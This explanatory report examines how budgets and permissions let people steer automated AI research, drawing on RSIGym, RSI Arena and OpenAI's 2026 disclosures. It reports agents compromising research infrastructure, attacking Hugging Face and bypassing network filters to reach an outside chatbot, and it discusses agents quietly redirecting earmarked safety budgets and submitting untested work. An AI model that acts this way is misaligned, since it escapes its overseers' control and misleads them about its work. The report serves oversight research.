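# Steering automated research with compute, time and tool budgets

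## What would it mean to steer automated research with a budget?

In automated research, an artificial intelligence (AI) system does work that a scientist or engineer would otherwise do. A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, writes and runs experiments, analyses the results and decides what to try next. Many research agents work on AI itself, where experiments are computer programs. These agents now produce more than people can read, and researchers and AI companies have begun to ask how people can still direct the work. One option is to give an agent a budget, which is a limited amount of some resource (computing time, money, hours) that it can plan around. A person then decides how much the agent may use and on which lines of work, and leaves the individual experiments to the agent.

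Consider a laboratory with 100 units to spend each month, where one unit is a fixed bundle of computing time and money. It has two research directions, which are lines of work defined by their question or approach and broader than a single experiment. Direction A looks for training methods that raise a language model's test scores, and direction B looks for ways to detect unsafe behaviour in the same model. The director gives 50 units to each and lets research agents do the work. The next month she gives 20 units to A and 80 to B. She presumably expects more research on B, but she may not get it, because the agents choose the experiments and may also decide which ones count as A or B.

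### The research loop and what it uses up

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which a research agent tries to improve another AI model, the target. The agent proposes a change, which may be new training examples, a different training setting or a rewrite of the harness (the program through which the target uses tools and carries out tasks). It trains or edits a candidate, tests it, and reads the scores and logs before choosing the next change. In one run, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the tasks were command-line jobs. Over successive tests, the agent found that the target mishandled its command shell, had trouble with truncated output and got stuck in loops, and it changed the harness to address each fault. Stronger training did not help, so the agent trained the target more lightly.

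The choice of what to try next matters most for steering. In that run, the agent held back on training and worked on the harness based on its own reading of the results, without being asked. One such choice is a detail of method, but a few hundred in a row can change the direction of the research.

Each turn of the loop also uses resources. The agent's reasoning uses tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes and that suppliers charge for. Training and testing use time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. Every step takes time, and many use paid services such as other companies' models or rented computers. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set limits on these resources when they asked ten agents to turn the same raw language model into a working assistant. Each agent had 1,000 GPU-hours, $300 of credit for model calls and 144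 hours of elapsed time. It could hold at most 16 GPUs at once, run a single job for at most 24 hours and store up to 400 GiB of files. The agents shared a cluster of 64 GPUs, and queues, memory errors and storage quotas took up much of their time. An agent could run short of time while it still had plenty of GPU-hours, so GPU-hours alone do not show how much work it could do.

The effect of a budget also depends on what it excludes. In RSIGym, each run had $500 for the platform's services, while Meng and colleagues billed the research agent's own reasoning separately. A budget like this charges the agent for experiments but not for deliberation.

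### Why people look beyond reading the results

The simplest way to stay in charge is to read what the agents produce, but the volume makes that hard. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents, each writing about 1,000 tokens a second, would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, a gap of about 10,000 to one. The estimate of agent output is high because it assumes they write without pause on recent hardware, and laboratory heads don't read every line of every notebook anyway. But cutting the output a hundredfold would still leave a gap of 100 to one. The Decoder reports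 that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Reading has another weakness, even when there is little to read. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, an agenda for research on keeping people in the loop, separates destination-focused from direction-focused work. Destination-focused work has an end state that a person can check, such as a program that passes its tests. In direction-focused work, a researcher picks a path without knowing where it leads. Overseeing this work is more like managing a portfolio, because a person needs to know which paths the agent explored, which it skipped, and whether it skipped them because of its priorities, a shortage of tokens, incompetence or sabotage. In the laboratory with 100 units, the director can reject bad work by reading it, but she can't tell from an excellent report on A that the agents have neglected B.

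A decision about resources comes before the work and takes little of her time. People have also so far kept this part of research for themselves. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) list prioritising ideas and allocating computing resources as typical tasks of a research scientist, along with forming hypotheses and designing experiments. They also expect human oversight to decline as AI does more of the work. OpenAI classifies its agents' work with a scheme from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The scheme's first phase is deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. OpenAI says people there still set the research priorities. Steering by budget means that people keep the first phase and delegate most of the others.

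### Budgets, permissions, goals and stops

Besides setting a budget, the director can use permissions, which are rules on which tools, data or settings an agent may use, regardless of how much it spends. RSIGym sets permissions separately from the budget. To restrict an agent to harness work, Meng and colleagues withdrew the service that trains models, so the agent could not use it even with money left. To restrict an agent to work on training data, they left the service on and fixed every training setting. Permissions work well when two directions need different tools. They do little when both directions use the same tools, and they cannot set a proportion between them, such as 20 to 80.

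Foster's *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds a distinction between what an agent can do and what it has authority to do on its principal's behalf. An agent that can delete a database may have no authority to do so for a given goal. Software permissions control ability, and they match the director's intentions only as closely as she has written them down.

An explicit goal is a result or measure that the agent is told to achieve. In RSI Arena, all ten agents were told to train the strongest model possible within their resources. Huang and colleagues named no target benchmark and left the methods open, but the agents took similar approaches. All ten trained on public instruction data, and six then trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. An agent can follow its goal and still do damage in an area that the goal leaves out. The instruction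 in RSI Arena did not mention safety, and three of the ten finished models gave more harmful help than the raw model on a test with dangerous requests.

A stop suspends or ends work. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A stop is the natural choice in an emergency because it doesn't require a forecast of what the agents will do. It is a poor way to choose research directions, because stopping work in one direction doesn't start work in another.

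### Limits and budgets

Foster distinguishes a limit from a budget, though people often use both words for the same number. An operating system enforces a limit when it terminates a program that exceeds its memory allocation, whatever the program was trying to do. A budget is a constraint that "the agent must reason about", and it may cover money, time, tokens or even risk. Foster argues that a system should predict spending and step in early, because the money is already spent by the time a limit kills the process. An agent close to the end of its budget should simplify its plan, accept lower quality or ask for a larger budget.

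Seeing its budget can change which experiments an agent runs. Suppose that B has 50 units and that a full training run uses 30. An agent that cannot see the limit may start a second run after the first, and the system will stop it two thirds of the way through. An agent that can see its balance knows after one run that 20 units remain, and it can spend them on a smaller test that finishes. RSIGym both lets the agent check its balance at any time and stops work that costs money when the balance reaches zero.

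An agent that can see its budget B may plan around it in ways the director did not foresee, for instance by choosing questions that use little of B over the important ones.

### A test of directional control

The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, in which AI makes companies vastly more productive while people keep "directional control". In that scenario, the phrase describes a hope, but it becomes testable if it means how much a human decision about direction changes what is actually researched. The test is to change the human's allocation, hold everything else fixed (the total, the model, the permissions, the wording of the goal and the starting materials) and see whether the mix of research changes.

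RSIGym offers a pattern for such an experiment because its designers can vary the budget while keeping permissions and evaluation the same. They varied the size of the budget and compared scores. To measure directional control, an experimenter would instead vary how the budget is split and compare the work the agents do. Let x be the number of units the director assigns to A, and y the number the agents spend on A's question, as judged by an independent reader who ignores the agents' own labels. Directional control is the change in y divided by the change in x.

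In the laboratory, x, the director's planned spending on A, falls from 50 units in the first month to 20 in the second. If y, the agents' actual spending on A, also falls from 50 to 20, the ratio of the changes is 30/30, or 1, and she has full control over the mix. If the agents spend 48 units on A in the first month and 45 in the second, the ratio is 3/30, or 0.1, and she has almost no control. The first month alone would have shown an almost perfect match between her plan and the work, because the agents would have split their effort nearly evenly whatever she did. She could discover this only by changing the plan.

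The comparison has two practical difficulties. It needs many runs, because research agents behave differently from run to run; Meng and colleagues had one run for each setting and rightly claimed no trend in score from doubling the budget. Somebody also has to decide which question an experiment serves, which is awkward when a study of unsafe behaviour also yields a better training method. Easier measures exist, but they measure different things. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing goes to experiments designed by people and how much to those designed by AI. That ratio can indicate how far a company trusts its agents' judgement, but a laboratory could let agents design every experiment and still have a mix that follows the director's split exactly.

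A budget might control how much agents do, the mix of directions they pursue, or what they conclude, and a director could easily mistake one for another. Cutting the total from 100 to 50 units controls how much they do. Changing the split controls the mix, to the extent that the ratio is above zero. The director has less control over what they conclude. In one RSIGym run, a model called Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself. On the six tasks it used to compare candidates, the one it chose scored 0.7500 against 0.5816 for its starting point. On all 37 tasks in the official evaluation, the system it submitted scored 0.5626 against 0.5666, which is no gain. A budget can pay for better checking, but it cannot make an agent check. On two of five benchmarks, GPT-6 Sol submitted its system without completing a single test of it, having spent 6.5 per cent of its money across all five.

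### What decides whether a budget steers

A budget has no effect on an agent that would have behaved the same with more. A binding budget is one small enough that the agent would have done something different with a larger one, and many budgets may not meet that condition. In RSI Arena, Gemini 3.8 Flash ended its work after 12 of its 144 hours and 19 of its 1,000 GPU-hours, and people rated its model above those of two agents that had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each. Money left over does not settle the matter, however. Opus 5 spent $440 of its $500 on the command-line tasks in RSIGym, and $869 when Meng and colleagues allowed it $1,000. If that difference is more than chance between two single runs, the smaller budget was binding with $60 still in the account. (The larger one bought a lower score.)

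Even if the budget binds, the agents may still be able to redirect it. If the director reserves 80 units for B, the agents can spend them on the questions within B that lie closest to A, or on building a data set that mostly serves A. The budget is then fungible, meaning that units given for one purpose in effect support another. Agents could do this without hostile aims. Lermen argues that work on capabilities has clean scores while work on safety mostly lacks them, and an agent that looks for measurable progress would drift towards A for that reason alone.

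Instead of dividing the budget, the director could state a goal. She could give the agents all 100 units and tell them to build a detector that catches nine unsafe answers in ten. If B has a trustworthy measure, this is probably the more direct instruction, and the agents can decide how to use the units themselves. Without such a measure, giving B a share of the budget at least keeps the work going without setting the agents a score to maximize, but she will then find it hard to tell whether her 80 units achieved anything.

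## Does AI research follow the compute it is given?

In the laboratory with 100 units, the director moved 30 units from A to B and expected the research to move with them. Whether it does depends partly on how much A needed those units. The two main inputs to AI research are computing power, or compute, and labour, meaning thinking up experiments, writing the code and reading the results. If A's agents can make up for lost compute with extra labour, the cut slows A less than the director intended. A compute budget therefore steers research well only where compute is scarce and labour is a poor substitute for it.

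### Compute and labour in a simple formula

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one, the Cobb–Douglas function, gives the rate of research progress P as

P = C^a × L^(1−a)

where C is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly progress depends on compute. With a at 0.5, progress is the square root of C times the square root of L. A laboratory that loses four fifths of its compute and keeps its staff then works at √0.2, or 0.447, of its old rate. Five times less compute makes progress about 2.2 times slower.

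Under this formula, the director's change affects progress less than it affects compute. Moving A from 50 units to 20 cuts its compute by 60 per cent but its progress by only 37 per cent, since √0.4 is 0.63. B gains 60 per cent more compute and 26 per cent more progress. A's progress would not fall if its agents did two and a half times as much work as before, for example by planning experiments more carefully, stopping bad runs early or testing ideas on smaller models.

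Cobb–Douglas assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for lost compute. A more general formula drops that assumption:

P = [0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The new number, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. At σ = 1 the formula turns into Cobb–Douglas with a = 0.5. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of compute then puts a ceiling on progress. For a laboratory whose compute falls to a fifth, the formula gives these results:

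| σ | Progress with the same labour | Labour needed to restore the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% of the old rate (1.9 times slower) | 2.4 times as much |
| 1 | 45% (2.2 times slower) | 5 times as much |
| 0.5 | 33% (3 times slower) | no amount is enough; progress never passes 40% |

People who forecast AI progress mostly treat a low σ as an obstacle, because it would stop millions of agents from speeding up research in proportion to their numbers. But a low σ helps a director who steers by budget. At σ = 0.5, A's agents cannot make up for her cut by working more.

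### Why the estimates disagree

The most direct evidence on σ in AI research comes from data on four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, and it supports opposite conclusions depending on how compute is measured. If compute is measured as raw computing power, it became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies raised their compute per employee by far more than the change in price. The estimated σ is then 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour and compute easy to swap. If compute is measured as the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model, it became more expensive, because the largest models grew so quickly. The companies hardly changed their mix of labour and compute in response, and the estimated σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ makes no sense in the formula, but the estimate is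 statistically indistinguishable from zero, where neither input can replace the other.

The estimate near zero is less trustworthy than its standard error suggests. Companies rarely publish what they spend on research compute, so the analysis applies one reported ratio of research to training spending, for OpenAI in 2024, to every company and year. This nearly fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which makes that number look unresponsive to price. The estimate of 2.58 is also questionable because it treats an experiment on a tiny model as a fair stand-in for one on a huge model.

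Researchers lean towards seeing compute as the constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced every employee, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. With 900 times as much labour and a = 0.5, the Cobb–Douglas formula predicts 30 times faster progress. The researchers guessed between 2 and 20 times, which corresponds to an a between about 0.56 and 0.90, and most named the running time of experiments as the main limit. Their guesses may be lower partly because of crowding, since 900 times as many workers would duplicate one another's work. The sample is also small, and all five came from the interviewers' own networks.

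*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that labour counts for more. It compares an ordinary AI company, which has 4,000 researchers and a year to work, with a slow one that has 800 researchers, a week, and the same total compute. The slow company would surely achieve much less, and the author guesses that the ordinary one would match it within a tenth of the year. A third company has the ordinary one's compute but 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast. If losing that much labour slows progress by a factor of ten, gaining it should speed progress up by at least about as much, and the author guesses a factor of 20.

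One possible objection is that losing a resource may hurt more than gaining it helps. A farmer who loses most of his water loses most of his wheat, but having a hundred times more water than he needs would add little. The author replies that AI research has increased its compute by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without reaching such a limit. A commenter answers that research is limited by the number of experiments near the largest scale, and that this is not the quantity that grew. In the commenter's view, nobody could have invented reasoning models by running any number of tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The author responds that a company could aim at a smaller model and optimise it with many near-scale experiments, though it would give up a few years of progress.

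The disagreement is about whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. Forethought's interviewees give examples where they may not, such as training a model on human preferences, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. Where small experiments do predict large-model results, agents can replace one large experiment with careful reasoning and many small ones, and a director who cuts their compute will slow them less than she expects.

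### When the researchers themselves run on compute

So far L has stood for labour that does not depend on the supply of chips, but research agents run on the same kind of chips as their experiments. Suppose the laboratory splits one pool of compute between experiments and the agents' reasoning, and labour is proportional to the compute that runs the agents. With a = 0.5, an even split is best. If the director cuts the pool to a fifth, experiments and labour both fall to a fifth, and progress falls to √0.2 × √0.2 = 0.2 of its previous rate. Research becomes five times slower, whereas a laboratory of human researchers would have become 2.2 times slower. The value of σ does not affect the fivefold slowdown, because both inputs shrink together.

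That result requires a budget that covers both the agent's reasoning and its experiments. Under a budget like RSIGym's, which leaves out reasoning, an agent short of money could still think longer about each experiment. A director who wants firm control over direction A would have to count its agents' tokens as well as GPU-hours against A's budget.

The balance between the two inputs is also changing quickly, because agent use is growing faster than data centres. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day in October 2026, 11 times as much as in May. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a short analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson calculates that rate by valuing the usage at OpenAI's list prices.

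Before agents, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers. More of them named talent than compute as the factor that limited their choice of projects, and they cited missing data more often than missing compute as a reason for rejecting a project. If agents now supply much of the talent, compute should become the scarcer input, and a compute budget would steer AI research better than it would have a few years ago. OpenAI expects something similar, calling compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

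### Some directions barely use compute

The exponent a may differ between research directions. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time limits small experiments more than compute does. One of them said that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrow task) uses a small fraction of compute and is held back mostly by a lack of talent. The same researcher said that abundant labour could achieve a lot in prompts and scaffolding, another name for the harness. Work on new architectures or training methods for the largest models needs big runs, and labour can improve the design of those runs but can't remove the need for them.

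Suppose A studies large training runs and has an a of 0.9, while B studies small tests and has an a of 0.1. Halving their compute slows A to 54 per cent of its old rate but B only to 93 per cent. Raising B's compute from 50 units to 80 speeds it up by only 5 per cent. If the director halves both allowances just to save money, the laboratory's work shifts towards B because A slows far more, even though nobody decided that it should.

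Large experiments also need a minimum amount of compute, which a smooth formula does not capture. If a full training run takes 30 units, a research direction with 50 units can complete one. If its allowance is halved to 25 units, it can complete none, so the direction stops unless its agents find a smaller experiment that answers the same question. A theoretical direction may use only a few GPU-hours a month, so the same cut would not affect it. To slow it, the director would have to limit the agents' reasoning tokens or remove the agents.

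CSET's survey supports the same conclusion. Researchers who used more compute worried more about getting enough of it and more often named it as their top priority for extra funding. CSET concludes that giving or withholding compute may promote or constrain some kinds of AI research but affect others less.

### What laboratories disclose about their own allocation

OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent tokens a day in October, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Both figures are based on the prices that outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own cost is probably lower. The median had risen by 62 per cent in a month and the 90th percentile by 105 per cent. Because the 90th percentile is nearly ten times the median, either researchers get very different allowances or many of them stop well short of any limit.

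OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. The Russian technology site iXBT puts the number of respondents at 101 in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two answers are consistent with Cobb–Douglas if a is about 0.59. Losing either 30 per cent of its compute or 40 per cent of its people would then leave a team at 81 per cent of its old rate, and the agents would be worth roughly a 23 per cent gain in progress. This is a rough reading of a hypothetical question, but it suggests that researchers at a leading laboratory regard agent labour and compute as exchangeable over a few months, which is the condition that weakens a compute budget.

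According to the same report, documented workweeks on safety and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend) rose by 77 per cent between January and September, the largest absolute increase among OpenAI's major research areas. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires and to existing researchers who moved into the field, and says growth picked up markedly after its response to the Hugging Face incident in July. Workweeks measure human effort, so the share of compute going to this work could have risen or fallen over the same period.

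In July 2023 OpenAI announced one of the largest earmarks (parts of a budget reserved for one research direction) in AI safety. It set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. This could have meant a fifth of those chips for all four years or a fixed amount of computing spread over them. On either reading, the team's share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the company bought more chips.

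In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved their team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share of compute and that its leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs. OpenAI did not regularly publish how much of the promised compute the team received, so outsiders could learn of the shortfall only from people who left or talked to the press.

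Laboratories have since disclosed little that would settle the question. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new monitoring systems. The remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, include no figure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a figure of 20 per cent for the compute that monitoring takes, relative to the model use being monitored. That figure does not show how much compute goes to safety research, because monitoring is part of running agents safely and a laboratory can do it in full without doing any safety research.

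Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track how they distribute compute and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than staff. They consider both measures relatively straightforward to collect. Because the numbers are commercially sensitive, they suggest that governments build confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that outside groups estimate the distribution of compute from public sources in the meantime. Knowing the share of compute that goes to safety would let outsiders check a promise like the one made in 2023, but it would not tell them whether the research labelled as safety was any good.

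### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's training pauses were a blunt way to steer research with compute, because they withdrew it from whole classes of work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs training programs in isolated containers, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL, training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned RL run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

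On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, then its most capable upcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted Astra work to more secure environments. According to OpenAI's September post, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in RL fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These percentages imply that other models had been using about three times as many GPUs as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI interprets this as substitution, and some of its researchers described finding other work for compute that they could no longer use on Astra.

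The restriction clearly changed which models the researchers worked on, but it had almost no effect on total GPU use, which is the figure that matters to anyone hoping a pause will slow AI research as a whole. It is unclear whether the restriction changed the questions they studied. A team that planned to test a new reward method on Astra could have run the same test on a smaller model, which would shift the GPU figures without changing the research direction. The figures also cover only two adjacent periods, within one company and one type of training, so other events that week may account for some of the shift.

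OpenAI steered research more precisely by choosing the order in which work resumed. It moved safety and alignment workloads to the new secure environments first, and most of the Astra compute in the RL data between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. For a few weeks, a safety experiment on Astra could get chips when a capabilities experiment on Astra could not. This advantage lasts only until the other workloads resume, and capabilities researchers who could use other models did not have to wait.

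A wider pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed network filters and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Where research agents ran on those models, the pause cut labour as well as experiments, and the formula predicts the largest slowdown when both are cut. Yet the median researcher's agent use was 62 per cent higher in October than in September. Either the pause ended quickly or researchers switched to less capable models, as they had in August.

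## How is a budget enforced on a research agent, and how do agents spend it?

OpenAI carried out its pauses by shutting down services that many researchers shared. A budget for a single research agent needs finer control, because the agent requests machines and models at all hours and a person can't approve each request. Meng and colleagues built automatic enforcement into RSIGym, then gave six agents the same allowance and recorded how each spent it.

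### From request to charge

In RSIGym, one platform provides every service that costs money. An agent can ask it to train the target model, run that model, test a candidate, collect worked solutions from a stronger model, or open a sandbox (an isolated computer for running programs). Every request includes a key unique to the run, which the platform uses to look up what the run may do and how much money it has left.

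Suppose an agent has $60 left and requests a training job. The platform checks whether the key permits training with the requested settings, then checks the balance. If either check fails, the job doesn't start. If both pass, the job runs and the platform charges the account for what it used, say $22. The platform records the charge in a ledger, a running record of all charges, and checks the agent's next request against the remaining $38. When the money runs out, the platform stops paid work.

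A platform can enforce a budget only if the agent has no other way to reach the machines. In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine and kept the model and GPU keys on a separate one, so agents could use models and GPUs only through the platform. The platform charged for each model call and GPU-hour and stopped jobs that broke the limits.

A ledger records spending by service, so it would show the director that an agent spent $22 on training and $9 on tests, but not whether the training was for direction A or direction B.

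### Setting money aside

Charging for work only after it is done can let an agent overspend. Suppose direction B has 20 units left and an agent requests a job that will use 30. If the platform checks only that the balance is above zero, the job starts and B ends up 10 units overdrawn. If the agent requests five such jobs at once, each passes the check and B could end up 130 units overdrawn.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer that agents run on, closes the gap with reservations. A simple check rejects a job that cannot fit in the budget but sets nothing aside for one that can. A reservation deducts the most the job could use before it starts, and the system corrects the deduction once it knows the actual use. The system would then refuse the 30-unit job before it started. Each deduction also counts against the process that made it and every process above it, so an agent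 working on B could not enlarge B's budget by starting helpers.

*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets, and proposes a similar remedy. Before each model call, the program estimates an upper bound on the cost, adds a safety margin and deducts the total from the budget. It refuses any call that would break the cap and refunds the excess after a successful one. This guarantees that spending stays within the cap only if the estimate is an upper bound, the supplier respects the limit on the length of the answer, and the cost reported afterwards is no lower than the supplier's bill.

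Reservations make part of the budget temporarily unusable. If B has 50 units and a job reserves 40 but uses 25, then 15 units that could have gone to a small experiment sit idle until the job ends. Failures can also use up budget. *Token Budgets* counts the whole reservation as spent when a call fails, and *Agent libOS* charges the maximum when a job's usage can't be determined.

Systems also differ in what happens when the budget runs out. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, describes a spending cap that pauses an agent session once it is reached. The user can then raise, lower or remove the cap. A pause suits a research director better than ending the session, since she can look at what the agent has found before deciding whether to spend more on that direction. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a softer method, in which the model sees a running countdown of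 its tokens and uses it to set priorities and finish gracefully. In Foster's terms, the countdown is a budget and Avilla's cap is a limit.

### Permissions and tracks

RSIGym's designers can withdraw a service, lock its settings, or restrict a setting to a list of approved values. They can also decide which stronger models an agent may learn from and whether its sandboxes can reach the internet.

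Meng and colleagues used these permissions to create three tracks. In the data track, the agent may change only the training examples, and in the harness track, only the harness. In the joint track, it may change both, along with the training settings, and only the starting model is fixed. All three tracks run on the same platform with the same kind of budget, so switching tracks requires changing only the permissions.

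If an agent has a $500 budget but no permission to train, it can spend all $500 on the harness. Withdrawing a permission therefore shifts spending to whatever is still allowed without reducing the budget. A director who wants less work on training without more work on the harness would have to cut the budget as well.

### Six agents with $500 a run

The main experiment used the joint track. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each tried to improve the same raw model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. Each agent did a separate run for each of five benchmarks, with $500 a run and $2,500 in total. The benchmarks were:

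- SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software (100 tasks)
- Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs (89 tasks)
- AIME, a mathematics competition (60 problems from 2024 and 2025)
- GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions (100 questions)
- SkillsBench, limited here to science, office and finance work (37 tasks)

The agents had to produce their own training examples during the run and could not train on the test tasks. For every submission, Meng and colleagues checked whether any text overlapped with the tests, where the trained model came from and whether the record of the run contained irregularities. All submissions passed.

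Because the starting scores differed widely, they compared agents by the share of the remaining gap that each one closed. For a starting score s₀ and a final score s, that share is

(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Opus 5 raised the software score from 0.1767 to 0.5033, which closed 40 per cent of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The RSI-Index averages this share over the five benchmarks, so an index of 0 means no change and 1 means a perfect system.

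| Research agent | Spent (share of $2,500) | Hours | Software | Command line | Maths | Science | Skills | RSI-Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 (76%) | 45 | 40% | 18% | 97% | 66% | 20% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 (83%) | 32 | 43% | 13% | 94% | 70% | 8% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 (44%) | 39 | 43% | 12% | 82% | 66% | 14% | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 (54%) | 19 | 22% | 13% | 83% | 68% | 19% | 0.41 |
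| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 (34%) | 18 | 1% | 13% | 84% | 61% | 7% | 0.33 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 (6.5%) | 16 | 2% | 8% | 75% | −2% | 21% | 0.21 |

The hours cover all five runs and include the final tests. The agents improved the target in 29 of the 30 runs, and the exception was a GPT-6 Sol run on the science questions.

Agents spent between 6.5 and 83.3 per cent of their budgets. Meng and colleagues conclude from the four leading agents that spending does not explain the ranking. Opus 5 came first while spending $173 less than Opus 5.5, and DeepSeek beat Astra while spending $247 less. GPT-6 Sol, which spent the least, had the best result on SkillsBench.

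Over all six agents the link between spending and the index looks stronger, because the two that spent least also came last. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.89 between spending and the index and 0.94 between hours and the index. Six agents from three companies are too few to separate the effect of money from the quality of the models, and an agent may spend more because it finds more to fix. Progress per dollar also varied between agents. GPT-6 Sol achieved 43 per cent of Opus 5's index while spending 8 per cent as much.

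The same budget cut would affect agents differently because their spending varies so much. GPT-6 Sol spent an average of $32 a run and Opus 5.5 spent $417. If the director halved the allowance to $250, Opus 5.5 would have to cut its usual spending by about 40 per cent, while GPT-6 Sol would probably be unaffected. A director would need to know how much an agent usually spends to tell whether a budget would constrain it.

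Huang and colleagues found no link between computing time and results in RSI Arena. Across their ten agents, GPU-hours had a rank correlation of −0.21 with human ratings of the finished models and −0.01 with progress on benchmarks. With ten agents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in size to stand out from chance, so neither figure is evidence that using less compute helps.

### What extra money bought

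Meng and colleagues repeated four runs with $1,000 instead of $500, using Opus 5 and Astra on the software and command-line tasks. Three of the four scores improved. Astra gained 7 successful attempts out of 300 on software and 5 out of 267 on the command line, both gains of less than 0.03 in score. Opus 5 gained more than Astra on software but lost 16 attempts on the command line, a drop of 0.06. No run used up its $1,000.

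These differences are hard to distinguish from chance. If attempts were independent, two equally good systems would typically differ by nearly 0.04 on tests of this size. Astra's gains are smaller than that, and Opus 5's loss is less than twice that. Each configuration also had only one run.

The evaluation may have favored larger budgets, because the agents could test candidates during development on the same tasks that decided the final score. A larger budget pays for more of these tests, so it should raise the score a little even if the agent learns nothing general. The scores therefore don't measure how well the systems would do on new tasks. This possible advantage also makes the weak effect of doubling the budget harder to dismiss.

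On the command line, Opus 5 used nearly the same share of both budgets. It may have scaled its plans to the money available, but with only one pair of runs, the similarity could be a coincidence.

The same research group had seen extra spending go to waste in an earlier experiment. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) had four agents improve the same raw model on six benchmarks, mainly by designing training data. Each of the 24 runs had a $500 budget and a nominal limit of 16 hours. The median run spent $62.51 on valid candidates and took 6.55 hours, and costs ranged from $4.80 to $363.77. On the science questions, only the two cheapest runs, which cost $4.80 and $10.37, beat the raw model.

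In 23 of those 24 runs, the agent kept going after it first reached its best score. Eighteen of them ended on a worse attempt, and the other five matched the earlier best. On Terminal-Bench, the four agents spent between $24 and $97 after their best result. Some of this spending is unavoidable, because an agent can recognise its best score only by trying again and failing to beat it. Since the agents could submit their best earlier version, the later attempts cost money but did not lower the final score.

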